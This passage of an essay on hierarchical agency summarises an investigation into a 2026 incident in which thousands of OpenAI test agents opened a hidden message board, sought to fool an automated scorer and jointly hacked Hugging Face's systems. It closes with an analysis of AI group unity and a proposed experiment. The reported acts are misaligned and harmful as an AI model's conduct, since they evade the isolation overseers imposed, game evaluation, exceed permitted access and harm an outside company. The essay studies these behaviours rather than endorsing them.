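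In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit suggests judging a collection of agents by Dennett's test of whether treating the collection as one agent helps to predict what it does. He is interested in cases where both the whole and its parts pass the test. As far as he knows, nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of such cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 left investigators with an unusually detailed record of what copies of an AI do when they can communicate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, on a test of hacking skill. It had meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

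METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

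The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. In their written reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were reached. By the investigators' account, the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board.

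#### What OpenAI intended

A headline saying that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face would correctly identify whose systems did it, but would mislead readers about what the company intended. OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified method. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, and several agents wrote that they did not have permission for it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

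That doesn't settle whether people at OpenAI were reckless. By late June some agents were already leaving one another messages through the same internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system, which erased the messages, then approved new experiments on 7 July. If the people who approved them knew that the agents had been communicating, they took a foreseeable risk. If only the security staff knew, the company failed to share what it had learned. Wijk and colleagues could not answer this because their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

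#### How united the agents were

The evidence that the agents coordinated is strong. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to that agent. Agents shared files, divided the attack into separate jobs and appointed coordinators. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in, most quickly.

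Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others. These experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. One agent agreed to run one, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. People in organisations also make sacrifices for colleagues, but seldom for those they met that day.

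However, the board had no single point of control. The agent that had assigned so much of the work was not one of the main coordinators of the attack, and seems to have lost interest in it. Agents ignored requests to wait, overwrote one another's work and took one another's names by mistake. One announced a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to object. Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

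Agents could also stop one another. When one suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another rejected the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. No agent tried to warn a human about the attack.

The agents joined for different but overlapping reasons. An AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, often finding more than one per agent. By its labels, 97 were looking for information about the scorer, 89 for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 for a way to help their peers. Only 25 had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. These figures are approximate because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

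The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of those OpenAI started, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. About 500 others used the board without joining. The rest apparently never used it, so nobody knows how many would have joined if they had found it. Copies with the same weights could therefore end up attacking a company or working alone on a test, depending partly on what they happened to read.

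Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI to read roughly 1,300 very long records. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and warned that it might have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. That would be the same mistake human observers make about governments. The basic numbers depend less on the model's interpretation than the stories about particular agents do.

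The agents may have cooperated because of their training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to work with other agents in some situations, but the investigators did not look into this. If training is the explanation, the agents' unity came partly from OpenAI's decisions, although OpenAI hadn't intended them to cooperate in this way.

### Which kinds of unity AI would strengthen

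AI would probably help most with a leader's control over the levels below. A leader with AI staff would need less consent, and if an agent refused an order, the leader could replace it much faster than Kennedy could replace an admiral. A common goal would also be easier to spread, because a company can give thousands of copies of an AI the same training and instructions. Once a group had a goal, it might be better at finding another way to reach it when somebody blocked the first, as the agents on the message board repeatedly tried to do.

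The effect on knowledge is less certain. Connected copies can spread a discovery or a false belief within minutes, while unconnected copies may have no information about one another. AI also doesn't ensure that every act is planned. No human planned the attack on Hugging Face, and an organisation with thousands of agents can do many more things that nobody planned.

AI would leave disagreements among leaders largely unchanged. Anthropic's co-founders could still split evenly over a proposal, and Congress could still oppose the President. If two directors each had AI systems loyal only to them, the company might become more divided, since neither would depend on staff who also worked for the other. Courts and suppliers would keep their leverage over the company unless AI gave its leader enough force to ignore them.

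An outside observer may be unable to tell whether copies of an AI model are united with their leader or only with each other. Researchers could distinguish the two in a controlled experiment by giving a thousand copies of one model related tasks in a closed environment and letting a random half communicate. If the isolated copies also behaved alike, the cause would probably be their shared training, instructions or circumstances. If only the connected copies behaved alike, communication would be a better explanation.

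Halfway through, an authorised leader would tell the copies to pursue a different goal. If all of them switched, including any that had been risking their own tasks for the old goal, the leader would have real control. If the connected copies kept pursuing the old goal together, they would be united against the leader. Some might obey while others continued, as in many human organisations. The researchers could then give the copies an unlawful order and see whether those that refused could stop the rest, or the rest worked around them.

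Real incidents are harder to interpret because nobody has set up a comparison. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether a company's planned remedy would address the cause. For the Hugging Face attack, the most useful evidence would be how the same models behave in a similar test after a human orders the agents on the message board to stop.
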